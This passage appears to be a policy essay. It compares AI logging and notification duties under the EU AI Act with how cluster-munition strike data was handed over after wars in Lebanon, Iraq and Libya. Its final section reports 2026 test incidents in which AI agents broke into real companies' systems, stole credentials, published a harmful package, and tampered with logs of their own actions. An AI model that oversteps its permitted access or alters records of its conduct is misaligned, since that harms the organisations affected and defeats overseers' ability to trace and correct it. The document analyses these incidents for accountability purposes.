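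Two standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it, and firms that follow the European standard would be presumed to comply with Article 12 once the EU has cited it in its *Official Journal*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the international text had reached its final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, lists the international standard as a 2026 edition on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The European timetable gives 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970. If both dates hold, firms will have about six months to apply the standards before the logging duties begin.

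There may be little chance to correct the European text before then. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards. It lets a draft skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well, in which case comments from the consultation are held over for the next version.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 24970 that national bodies voted on until February 2026, describes the typical parts of a log entry: a time, a source, an event-type code, the data and a severity level. The provider chooses which events to log based on risk and must justify its criteria in the documentation. Possible triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and signs of bias. The draft states that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log" until a system is running, which is a good reason to log broadly at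 first.

The required log contents seem meant mainly for engineers. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists error codes and messages, their severity, failed operations, retries, recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These would help someone fix a crash, but a wrongly rejected application may produce no error message, because the system read it and returned a score as usual.

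CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) has a related limitation. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system that has wrongly rejected people since it went on sale could pass both checks.

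### When a lawful log cannot settle a question

Two papers from 2026 argue that a firm could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to answer basic questions about a single decision. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent had valid permission when it used its access. A bare log may show that the agent logged in at 02:14, but not who gave permission, what the permission covered, or whether somebody had withdrawn it at 02:00. In the agent case, those details determine whether the agent's visit to the supplier's server was ordinary or a break-in.

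Janssen concludes that answering such a question requires a record that also labels events with legal categories, such as "protected data", and shows how the events relate to each other. In one of his examples, an agent reads confidential files about a business deal and another agent sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. An investigator would need to know whether information from the files ended up in the messages, and a list of permitted actions cannot show that.

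Janssen's argument rests on logic. He designed an experiment to test it, in which three groups of experts would answer the same questions from increasingly detailed records, but he has not yet reported results. The argument is convincing for the agent case because the log he describes plainly lacks the permission. It helps less with hiring because he excludes questions of fairness, which concern patterns across many decisions.

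Mahale asks the harder question of which step in an agent's work caused the outcome. He invents an agent that takes four steps. The first and third have no effect. The second looks up a value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth copies that value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth steps. In the run he examines, both gave 1, so the outcome was 1.

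An investigator can test a step by rerunning it with a fresh random draw and measuring the average change in the outcome. If all later steps also get fresh draws, rerunning the useless first step lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, exactly as rerunning the decisive look-up does, because the look-up is rerun too. If the later steps reuse their original draws, the test correctly shows no effect for the first step and still shows a fall of 0.5 for the look-up. The investigator can reuse the original draws only if the log contains them, and Article 12 does not require it to.

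Even this method fails in about one run in ten. When the fourth step reverses the value, the look-up's direct effect and its effect through the fourth step cancel out, so the look-up appears to do nothing even though it is the decisive step. Mahale has designed but not run a study of how well ordinary logs identify causes in a real system, so it is unclear how often such problems would arise in practice.

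### A minimum record for the two cases

A useful minimum can require less than Mahale's. The supplier needs to find and delete the program, which it can do without knowing which step of the agent's work led to it. The following draft includes only what the recipients in each case would need.

| Field | Agent case | Hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | One number for the task, repeated at every step | One number per application, linked to contact details in a separate file |
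| Time | Start and end of each step, with the time zone | When the system scored the application, and when the employer sent the rejection |
| Version | The model, its software and the tools it could use | The system's version, settings and cut-off score |
| People | Who gave the instruction, and its exact words | Who set the cut-off, and any recruiter who read the application |
| Place or input | The address of each outside machine, and its owner if known | The application as the system received it |
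| Action or output | Each command, and whether it read, changed or created anything | The original score, and any reasons the system gave |
| Authority | Who allowed the access, what it covered and until when | Whether a recruiter could overrule the system before the rejection went out |
| Result | Anything left behind: its name, location, function and fingerprint | The final decision, separate from the score |
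| Group data | Not needed | Age group and similar details, in a separate file |

In the agent case, the "result" entry resembles the *Technical Annex*'s list for abandoned ammunition more than its list for unexploded shells. An army that shells a field can only estimate how many duds it left, but the agent's log can show which program the agent installed and in which folder. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the program's contents, lets the supplier and any other organisation search for identical copies.

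The "authority" entry covers Janssen's question about permission. It also overlaps with a security standard, quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, that calls for a record of who approved an important action, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. If nobody approved the agent's entry into the server, the log should record that, because a blank could also mean that someone forgot to fill it in.

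Writing down a model version's name may not be enough to prove that it was the one running. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) suggests that investigators will need a way to confirm the version, and notes that the Act has not yet defined one. A provider can change a model without changing the product's name, so the employer may need the software company's help to fill in this entry.

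When several agents share a task, different firms may hold their logs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then contains the whole decision. The shared reference number is meant to let someone join the logs later. Mahale proposes a similar identifier and a list of who holds each part.

The agent's log should not expose the supplier's confidential files a second time. If it stores every reply from the supplier's server, it may contain copies of those files. Recording each file's name, size and cryptographic hash would usually be enough for the supplier to identify what the agent had read.

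The random draws Mahale wants recorded are still worth keeping for the AI firm's own use, because the firm has to stop the agent from doing the same thing again. He estimates that a provider can build in this recording at no cost when it designs the system, but cannot add it afterwards.

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle in the hiring case. If each entry takes up one megabyte, a year of 200,000 applications comes to about 200 gigabytes, and seven years to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A more serious objection is that the employer would hold so many people's applications, and this objection gets stronger with every year it keeps them.

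### How long to keep the record

A British officer told the ICRC's meeting in 2012, twelve years before the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, that the country required its permanent joint headquarters to keep all targeting records for seven years. The records then went to a historical archive. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months.

If half of the wrongly rejected applicants find out within 12 months, half of the remainder in the next 12 months, and so on, the share who have found out after *t* months is 1 − 2^(−*t*/12). That share is 29 per cent after six months and 99 per cent after seven years.

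| Logs kept for | Share who find out in time | Of 4,000 people | Applications in store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | about 1,170 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 50% | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 years | 75% | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 years | 88% | 3,500 | 600,000 |
| 7 years | 99% | about 3,970 | 1.4 million |

The 12 months is an assumption, and it may be optimistic for people who have no reason to suspect the software. If it took three years for half of them to find out, keeping logs for six months would cover only 11 per cent of them, and keeping logs for seven years would cover 80 per cent. Some would never find out, however long the logs were kept. Applicants also need time to act before the logs are deleted, because a court can order a firm to produce only the logs it still has. If logs are deleted after six months, someone who takes three months to find a lawyer and write to the employer must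 have found out within the first three months. On the original assumption, only 16 per cent would.

Short retention also hampers the regulator, which has to compare decisions from before and after an update to see whether it made the system worse. Under a six-month rule, all the earlier entries are gone six months after the update, possibly before anyone has complained.

CEN's draft European standard would partly solve this. Where the harm is irreversible, it would require the provider to set a retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source. Its definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person is unaware of it, which could cover discrimination in hiring. But the provider identifies the hazards and judges whether the harm is irreversible. A software company might argue that the harm to a rejected applicant is reversible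 because they can apply for another job, and so keep its logs for only six months.

### The case for deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, leaves that regulation in force. An application can reveal an applicant's address, career, family circumstances and illnesses. Someone could steal the archive, or the employer could use it for other purposes. The 98 per cent of applicants whom the system judged correctly in this example would bear these risks without benefiting from a longer log.

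The benefit also shrinks with time. Extending retention from three years to seven would help about 470 more of the 4,000 people wrongly rejected each year, but would add 800,000 stored applications. After three years, an applicant has little hope of getting the original job, though compensation may still be possible.

As a reasonable compromise, the employer could keep the full entries for three years and limit access to people handling complaints and investigations. It could then delete the applications and contact details, and keep the scores, versions, dates and broad age groups for another four years. A regulator could still see the pattern in the scores, but nobody could re-score an individual application. If an applicant brings a claim, the employer could keep that entry for longer, since the GDPR makes allowance for legal claims. The right number of years depends on how quickly people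 find out about problems, so regulators should measure that before they set the period.

The agent case needs less of a compromise. Its log contains less about private individuals, especially if the firm stores fingerprints of files instead of the files themselves, and a forgotten program can still do damage years later. Keeping the log for seven years seems reasonable.

### When the holder of the record disappears

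A retention period does little good if the record holder does not last that long. One participant in the ICRC's meeting noted that most examples of shared data came from the winning side. Members of Qaddafi's defeated army in Libya might be in hiding or dead, and the new government might have little or no information on what that army had fired.

AI firms can fail too. If a companion chatbot company went bankrupt while families were suing it over harm to their children, a buyer might want its users' chats, and users or regulators might try to block the sale.

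The families would have good reason to object to a sale of intimate conversations. But the chats would also be evidence of what the chatbot told its users, and the families might need them in court. Excluding the children's data from the sale would protect their privacy from the buyer, but it wouldn't settle who should keep the records until the lawsuits end.

The AI Act deals with only part of this problem. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a study of AI tools in human resources, notes that under Article 18, each member state decides what happens to a provider's technical documentation if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. Article 19 has no such provision for logs. If a software company goes bankrupt, the documentation for its hiring system could therefore survive for ten years while the logs of whom the system rejected are lost.

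A law could require the provider to deposit an encrypted copy of its logs with an independent archive and give the key to the regulator. A buyer could then take over the business without being able to read the old logs, and the archive could delete each entry on its normal date. This would cost money, so it makes most sense for high-risk systems and for agents that can change other organisations' computers. The provider would have to pay the archive in advance, because after a bankruptcy the archive would have to wait for payment along with the other creditors.

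## Handing strike data to those who control the land

Strike records help a contaminated village only after they reach the people who clear the land. Protocol V requires parties to hand them over without delay once active hostilities end. The handover began during the war in Iraq in 2003, but in Lebanon it took nearly three years after the 2006 war, even though Israeli units had recorded where they fired.

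### What a clearance team needs first

David McIvor, chief of operations in Libya for the UN Mine Action Service, told the ICRC's 2012 meeting what information his teams needed from those who had fought there. Most of his list concerned location: where the remnants lay, any markings around them, the target areas, the defensive positions at the time, the terrain and the direction of attack. Direction matters because munitions do not always land where an army aims them. If a team knows that rockets came from the south, it can search short of the target and beyond it before searching to either side. McIvor wanted all this in an easily read form, such as exact coordinates in the grid system that NATO armies use.

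He also asked what the target was, especially if it was a target of opportunity such as a convoy, and whether civilians used it too. He wanted the type and quantity of the munitions, and technical details such as the fuse. Finally, he asked for the dates of the conflict, the season, and how the environment might affect the remnants or the warning signs around them (in Libya, moving sand can bury both).

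Another clearance specialist at the meeting distinguished facts that are critical in the short term, such as an unfamiliar fuse, from the much more detailed targeting data a team needs before it can release land to residents. The ICRC similarly recommended that states quickly release any information on delayed fuses, self-destruction mechanisms and devices that set off a munition when someone handles it.

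The urgent facts are also the shortest to write down, because they apply to a type of munition rather than a particular strike. Human Rights Watch's *Clearance and Risk Awareness*, a chapter of its 2008 report on cluster munitions in Lebanon, lists under five headings the bomblets that UN-coordinated teams had cleared there by January 2008. A page or two of notes could have covered the dangers of all five, whereas the targeting data had to cover more than 900 strikes.

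### Why timing can matter more than completeness

Several clearance specialists at the ICRC's meeting called timing crucial. Families return so quickly that a clearance organisation may have only days to warn them. Even with an incomplete list, it can decide which districts to send its teams to. If it learns only that bomblets of a certain type fell on the east side of a village, it can put up signs there and show people a picture of the bomblet. Exact coordinates would be better, but if they arrive a year later, the families will already have walked through the fields.

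By the time late strike data arrives, residents may also have moved or destroyed the bomblets. In southern Lebanon, farmers who could not wait for a clearance team poked bomblets with sticks, threw rocks at them, burned them or ran them over with bulldozers. In one village, a clearance company found about 1,000 that residents had packed into wooden boxes. Johan den Haan of that company told Human Rights Watch that once people had moved the bomblets, his staff knew nothing about the footprint, the pattern that a strike leaves on the ground. Teams use the footprint to judge where a strike begins and ends, so an old coordinate is harder to use without it.

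The specialists disagreed about how much information to send. One thought that more was generally better, since teams could judge on the ground what was relevant. Another warned that too much low-quality information would take far too long to sort. Lieutenant Colonel Peter Sonnex of the UK Ministry of Defence said that British forces often shared only what was necessary, to avoid overloading the recipient.

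This is partly a disagreement about who should sort the data. Just after a war, the army that fired has a headquarters full of staff, while the recipient may have very few people. *Transitioning Mine Action Programmes to National Ownership* (Kendellen, 2012), a case study for the GICHD, reports that the Lebanese army's engineers were the country's only clearance capacity immediately after the fighting. It makes sense for the side that fired to pick out the urgent facts for a first message and send the bulk of its data soon afterwards, with a note on how reliable each part is.

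### Lebanon: 1,002 days

Israel and the armed group Hezbollah were at war from 12 July to 14 August 2006. Israel carried out about 90 per cent of its cluster munition strikes in the last 72 hours of the war, according to United Nations figures in Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*. The strikes were spread over some 1,400 square kilometres. By January 2008, clearance teams had confirmed contamination on 38.7 square kilometres, just under 3 per cent of that area, but residents could not know which of the remaining land was safe until a team had checked it.

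Israel had no duty under Protocol V to share its data. The Protocol entered into force 90 days after the fighting ended. Israel had helped negotiate it but had not ratified it when Human Rights Watch wrote in 2008, and was still not a party in 2012. Even if Israel had joined later, Article 4 would not have applied to these strikes, because it does not cover existing remnants.

Israel kept good records of its rocket strikes. An Israeli rocket platoon commander told Human Rights Watch that his unit received 16-digit target coordinates before each attack. The launcher's computer stored them, each crew also kept a handwritten log, and military intelligence collected the firing data when the unit went home. A reserve officer, who described the data as "one huge email," told a reporter that he could not understand why Israel did not simply pass it on to the United Nations.

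By September 2006, the UN had received a set of maps. Dalya Farran, a spokesperson for the Mine Action Coordination Centre, the UN office in Tyre that organised the clearance, called them useless because they had no coordinates or legend. UN News' *Lebanon*, which carried her remarks, also quotes David Shearer, the UN's humanitarian coordinator, as saying that coordinates could greatly speed up the work.

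Israel rejected the charge that it had refused to help. Its foreign ministry said the army gave maps of likely locations to UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, immediately after the ceasefire. An army lawyer told Human Rights Watch this was the best information the army could give within operational and military restrictions, and that she knew of no complaint from the coordination centre. Katz's *IDF*, a 2007 *Jerusalem Post* article, reports the army's statement that it had answered UNIFIL's requests and that UNIFIL sources had told it the information was helping.

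Both accounts could be largely true. Israel dealt with the peacekeepers, while the complaints came from a separate UN office. A map of likely areas might help a patrol avoid a hillside but be useless to a team deciding which terrace to search. But a misunderstanding cannot explain the whole delay, since the centre's complaint was public from September 2006 and the UN repeated its request many times.

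In October 2006, about eight weeks after the ceasefire, Israel gave UNIFIL maps of the mines it had laid during its occupation of southern Lebanon from 1982 to 2000, but it had not answered requests for the cluster munition data. The Spokesman-Review's *Israel provides U.N. maps of minefields* reports that the Security Council's ceasefire resolution had specifically called for the minefield maps, and that Israel had supplied earlier ones in 2000 and, as part of a prisoner exchange, in 2004.

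The resolution's explicit demand may explain the difference, but the minefield maps were also far less awkward to release. They showed where Israel had laid mines years earlier. The strike data concerned attacks that Human Rights Watch was already investigating and later described as possible war crimes, and a list of strikes can be used as evidence against the army that supplies it as well as to guide clearance teams.

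Without the data, teams found strike sites by searching and asking residents. Two days after the ceasefire they knew of 10 sites, according to Human Rights Watch. Some weeks later they knew of 405 and were learning of about 30 more a day, Farran told the broadcaster RFE/RL. In January 2008 they were still finding about 10 a month. *LEBANON* (2008), a report by the humanitarian news service IRIN, quotes Farran calling the missing strike data the biggest obstacle to clearance.

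Nearly half of the roughly 220 casualties recorded by May 2009 came in the first eight weeks. By early October 2006, bomblets had killed 14 people and injured about 90, according to UN figures in The Spokesman-Review. By May 2009 they had killed at least 20 and injured nearly 200, according to UN News' *Israel hands over cluster bomb maps to UN force in Lebanon*. The rate fell from almost two casualties a day in those eight weeks to about one every eight days over the next two and a half years. Nobody can say how many of the early casualties better data would have prevented, because many people would have gone home anyway. But Israel handed over its maps in May 2009, after all of these early casualties, and a handover in the first week would have come before most of them.

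UNIFIL received the strike data on 12 May 2009, 1,002 days after the fighting ended. It examined the data and prepared to pass it to the Lebanese army. By then, teams had cleared the surface of about half the known contaminated land. The Lebanese army had taken over the clearance on 1 January 2009 from the UN centre that had spent years asking for the data. Kendellen also records that the number of clearance teams fell from a peak of 60 in 2007 to 48 in 2008, and that funding declined in 2009.

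### What the data changed in Lebanon

The best evidence comes from a February 2010 report by the Secretary-General. By then, the Lebanese army's regional centre had checked the Israeli data on the ground for the area south of the Litani river. The report said that 26 of 116 potential strike locations proved to be contaminated, which brought the total number of known sites to 1,113. Even if all 26 were new, the data had contributed about 2 per cent of the total, and teams had found the rest by other means.

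| Date | Known strike sites | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two days after the ceasefire | 10 | Human Rights Watch |
| Some weeks later | 405 | RFE/RL |
| January 2008 | 962 | Human Rights Watch |
| February 2010, after the check | 1,113 | United Nations |

If teams had received a complete list on the second day, it could have directed them to hundreds of sites they had not yet found. The same list was much less useful in 2009 because they had already done most of the searching.

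The data was still worth having. At each of those 26 places, a farmer or a child could have found a bomblet before a team did. If each of the other 90 checks took a team two days, together they took 180 team-days, less than four days' work for the 48 teams Lebanon had in 2008. In August 2006, when the country had hardly any teams, a list in which three out of four locations turned up nothing would have been a much heavier burden.

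There is no clear sign that the data made clearance faster overall. Vibert (2009), a consultant writing in the month of the handover, cites Lebanese figures of just under 20 million square metres cleared and 16 million still contaminated. Global Issues' *LEBANON* (2011) puts the remaining area at 22 million square metres in September 2011, though this figure may include other kinds of munition. Clearance has continued into the 2020s, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor reports only 7 million square metres of cluster-contaminated land cleared in a recent five-year period.

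Salam (2010) called the maps Lebanon had received "incomplete and imprecise" in *Identical letters dated 29 October 2010 from the Permanent Representative of Lebanon*. His government wanted the date of each strike, the number and type of bombs, and aerial photographs or video of the targets before and after. Global Issues reports that a year later Major Pierre Bou Maroun, the head of the regional centre, told a reporter that the maps had no coordinates and were "papers for the trash".

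Bou Maroun's complaint is hard to reconcile with his own centre's visits to 116 locations, which it could hardly have made without some indication of where they were. He may have been thinking of the maps from 2006, or the 2009 data may have marked areas without exact points. Lebanon also had a political reason to call Israel's cooperation worthless, and Israel had one to call it generous. The letter's list of missing items is more informative than either side's description of that cooperation. A team that has a location but no date, quantity or type cannot estimate how many bomblets to expect in a field, or tell when it has found nearly all of them.

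### Iraq, Kosovo and Libya

In Iraq in 2003 the United States and its allies kept a shared database of explosive hazards. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Bolton of the US Joint Staff described it to the ICRC's meeting. Three days after the war began, coalition forces sent the relevant agencies everything in the database, including known minefields and cluster munitions. They then added daily reports of every cluster munition used. By the end of the ground campaign, months before states adopted Protocol V, they had reported more than 5,000 hazard areas.

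Bolton was describing his own side's work, and 5,000 is the number of reports, which doesn't show how accurate they were or how many casualties they prevented. A clearance specialist at the meeting did confirm that cooperation with the coalition had been very close. Bolton attributed part of the speed to the type of data, saying that data about hazards is much quicker to pass on than data about the use of explosives. A warning that a field contains bomblets need not reveal which unit fired them or what the target was. But he also listed the slow declassification of military data on hazard locations among the remaining problems, so even hazard data could be delayed.

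The ICRC's report gives no details of the information the United States shared on Kosovo, where NATO fought in 1999. Experts at the meeting cited that information and Israel's data as a sign that states not bound by the treaty are increasingly sharing such data. The Lebanon case shows that this practice guarantees little about when a state will provide data or how good the data will be.

In Libya in 2011, British forces recorded that one of their Storm Shadow cruise missiles had not reached its target. According to Sonnex, they told clearance agencies immediately, and British military personnel went with the clearance team on the ground. The United Kingdom was not then a party to the Protocol and acted on its own policy. The case was easy in one respect, since armies track large, expensive weapons like cruise missiles one at a time. No army could track each bomblet this way. But the handover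 worked because someone checked the result of the strike and knew whom to tell.

Accounts differ on the route other data took. A clearance specialist and a government expert recalled that information went through NATO headquarters with the approval of every participating state. Another government expert said that NATO supplied only general information, such as where operations had taken place, and that its members provided the details. No NATO directive required members to send data through headquarters. If every member has to approve a release, any one of them can delay it.

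One clearance specialist thought much of the information arrived because some of his colleagues were former soldiers with personal contacts, which sped things up. An expert from a NATO country objected that the alliance also had official advisers on the ground assigned to work with clearance organisations. Personal contacts can be faster than an official channel, but they don't help a local organisation that employs no former NATO officers, and they are lost when people change jobs.

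### Why some handovers worked

Part of the failure in Lebanon was a matter of format and would have been easy to fix. The launchers' computers already held the coordinates, so leaving them off a map saved no work and made the map nearly worthless to the recipient. In another country, the database itself lacked exact coordinates. A government expert from that country told the ICRC's meeting that its entries came from situation reports, which gave only the general area, amount and type of munitions, and that staff had to extract and process the information whenever someone asked for it. Daniel Eriksson of the GICHD warned that converting thousands of artillery strikes into a usable form could be a major task. An army can test the conversion on a small sample in peacetime, before anyone's safety depends on it.

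A named contact also needs the authority to release information. In France the joint military staff holds the data, but by 2012 France had shared it only after a political decision. In Ireland the foreign ministry is responsible for sending it, and Colonel Jim Burke said the armed forces were concerned about how quickly information moved. Bolton, summing up the discussion on transmission, said information had flowed well between people at lower levels, but politics still hampered exchanges at the top. A government could reduce this problem by authorizing its engineers in advance to release urgent safety facts and requiring political approval only for the rest.

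Enemies may also need an intermediary. Lebanon and Israel could use UNIFIL, which received both the minefield maps and the strike data. UNIFIL received the maps at a meeting of Lebanese, Israeli and UN generals, then gave them to the UN coordination centre and the Lebanese army. At such meetings, the people who will use a map can ask what it means. But an intermediary cannot make a state hand over information it wants to keep, and it adds a step at which complaints can get lost. It works best when it puts clearance staff in contact with the people who made the record.

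The user's own interest in clearance may matter more than any of these. Several government experts at the ICRC's meeting said that they shared data early because insurgents could otherwise collect unexploded munitions and make bombs from them. Australia had a similar experience in Vietnam, where the enemy took mines from an Australian minefield and used them to ambush Australian forces. In Iraq, the coalition's own soldiers and partners had to cross the contaminated ground, whereas Israel was withdrawing from Lebanon. Human Rights Watch cites a reported Israeli rule against firing cluster munitions into areas that Israeli troops would later enter, which suggests that commanders understood the danger and planned to keep their own soldiers away from it.

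An army can have an interest in handing over strike data even if it doesn't occupy the land, as Libya shows. NATO fought mainly from the air there, but its members wanted the new government to succeed. Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot told the ICRC's meeting that following the laws of war helped to win public support for French military action. This motive is less dependable than concern for the safety of one's own soldiers, and it is weakest where the data could embarrass the sender.

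An AI firm will often be closer to Israel's position than to the coalition's. Once its agent has finished with a supplier's server, the firm has no need to return to it, and the agent's log may be evidence in a claim against the firm. A duty to hand over the log should therefore specify the recipient, the minimum contents and the deadline, because the firm may have little reason to do more than the law requires.

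## Telling an organisation that an AI agent entered its systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI firms found out that models they were testing had entered the systems of real companies. The firms had to work out whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail, which makes these incidents the closest AI counterpart so far to a handover of strike data. The incidents happened during tests rather than commercial deployments. OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring their models' hacking skills and ran the models without some of the safeguards that their public products have.

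Handing over information should be easier after a test than in the haulage example, because the AI firm sets the task, runs the agent and has the log. The log also contains no customer's business secrets.

### Hugging Face and an unknown intruder

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the agents itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the model ran on an AI firm's servers or was one anybody could download.

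Staff first tried to read the record with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. Staff then used a downloadable model on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and matched these with logs from its own platform. It managed to retrieve the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion, but a smaller company might have had only the logs from its own platform.

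### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face again.

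Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Those matches suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and acknowledged this publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The Record noted that OpenAI did not say in this first statement what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside.

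OpenAI had earlier chances to find out. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes in its report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

### Whether OpenAI handed over its logs

There is no public evidence that OpenAI gave its logs to Hugging Face, though it may have done so privately. OpenAI said on 28 July that it had contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, but did not say what it contributed. According to the post-mortem, the reconstruction came from the retrieved logs and the platform's own logs. OpenAI's account of the contacts on 20 July mentions the matching credentials but no transfer of logs.

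Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, meaning their instructions and the steps they took. OpenAI had not publicly agreed as of 27 July, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026). Ticong pointed out that the organisation an agent targets sees only the activity on its own systems, while the agent's operator has the fuller record.

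Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts with two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI published a 37-page report for everyone else. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's report, with no code and without the prompt that OpenAI had given the agents. An account of what happened and when is useful to the public and to other AI firms, but a security team searching its own servers needs file names and commands.

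METR and Redwood also told Forlini that the agents had put a lot of effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. An army's list of strikes may be incomplete, but the weapons it used cannot alter that list. An AI firm therefore needs a copy of the log that the agent cannot reach, and should tell the recipient which entries the agent may have altered.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside investigators decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code in September from a trail of public web links that the agents had created. When the investigators told Hugging Face on 21 September, it knew that the agents had used such links but did not know about these ones. It said that the contents duplicated code it already had, and it had revoked the stolen keys among them in July. Its not knowing about the links may therefore have done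 little further harm, but links containing one company's stolen keys had stayed public for more than two months.

Another gap in the information probably caused more work. The agents had scattered harmless code from the hacking test around Hugging Face's network, and it closely resembled the tools that real intruders hide. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that responders rebuilt any system where they couldn't tell the difference, and rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure in all. A clearance team has the same problem when it has to treat every piece of scrap metal as a live shell. A list of what the agents left behind, and where, might have saved some of that work if it had arrived in time and Hugging Face could have trusted it.

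### The other organisations OpenAI had to tell

On 28 July OpenAI said its agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of the services directly. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed the same day that the agents had broken into something belonging to one of its customers.

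The owner of a service and the owner of an account on it are usually different people, so if OpenAI tells only the service, the account holder depends on the service to pass the message on. OpenAI should tell both, because the service can close the account and only the holder knows what was in it.

Some organisations may need no notice. The agents used public tools such as screenshot services without breaking into them, and a duty to report every such visit would make important notices easy to miss. But if an agent has stored data stolen from someone else on a service, the service should be told, because it can take the data down.

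### Anthropic searches its old logs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked whether the same thing had happened in its own tests. It began on Thursday 23 July and searched the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

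When Anthropic published, it had reached only two of the three affected companies and was still trying to contact the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion, though some news coverage might give the impression that one had. In the most serious incident, the model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Without the search, the affected companies might never have found out.

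In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic noticed that its July scan had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. These included another incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and said it had notified those affected. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had by then searched 481 million transcripts and found no case beyond the four.

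One of the July incidents affected people whom Anthropic had no obvious way to identify. A model published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used credentials stolen from that company. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and Anthropic later gave PyPI's staff the technical details. Anthropic's July account does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

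Anthropic's post did not name the package either. Corgea, a security firm, pointed to a likely match but warned that Anthropic had not confirmed it. Someone who ran one of the 14 systems could have read the post and still not known what to search for.

### Meta, Google and the UK's testers

Meta also said one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

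In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the test instead of the developer. It reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute is the natural party to send the notice because it set the task and could see what happened. Anthropic can help by explaining the model's behaviour and checking for similar cases elsewhere.

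### Two clocks

How quickly these firms acted depends on the starting date, so the table counts from both the day the agent got in and the day the firm connected the intrusion with its own agent. For Hugging Face, the table uses 11 July as the day of entry, because that is when OpenAI's timeline first records the agents obtaining data from inside Hugging Face's systems.

| Case | Agent got in | Firm made the connection | Firm sent notice | Days from entry | Days from discovery |
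|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | April | 24 July | 27 July | 88 to 117 | 3 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 182 to 251 | 39 at most |

All of these delays are far shorter than the 1,002 days that Lebanon waited for Israel's strike data. But an exposed password can lead to damage within hours, and counting from discovery makes a long delay look short. Anthropic's three days were mostly a weekend, but the organisation that its model entered in April had gone about three months without a warning. The search that led to the warning began only because another firm had published its own incident.

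A legal duty therefore needs both clocks, as in the haulage example. The entry could start a seven-day period for searching the logs, and discovery a one-day period for sending the notice. The deadline would be:

*notice due = the earlier of (discovery) and (entry + 7 days), plus 1 day*

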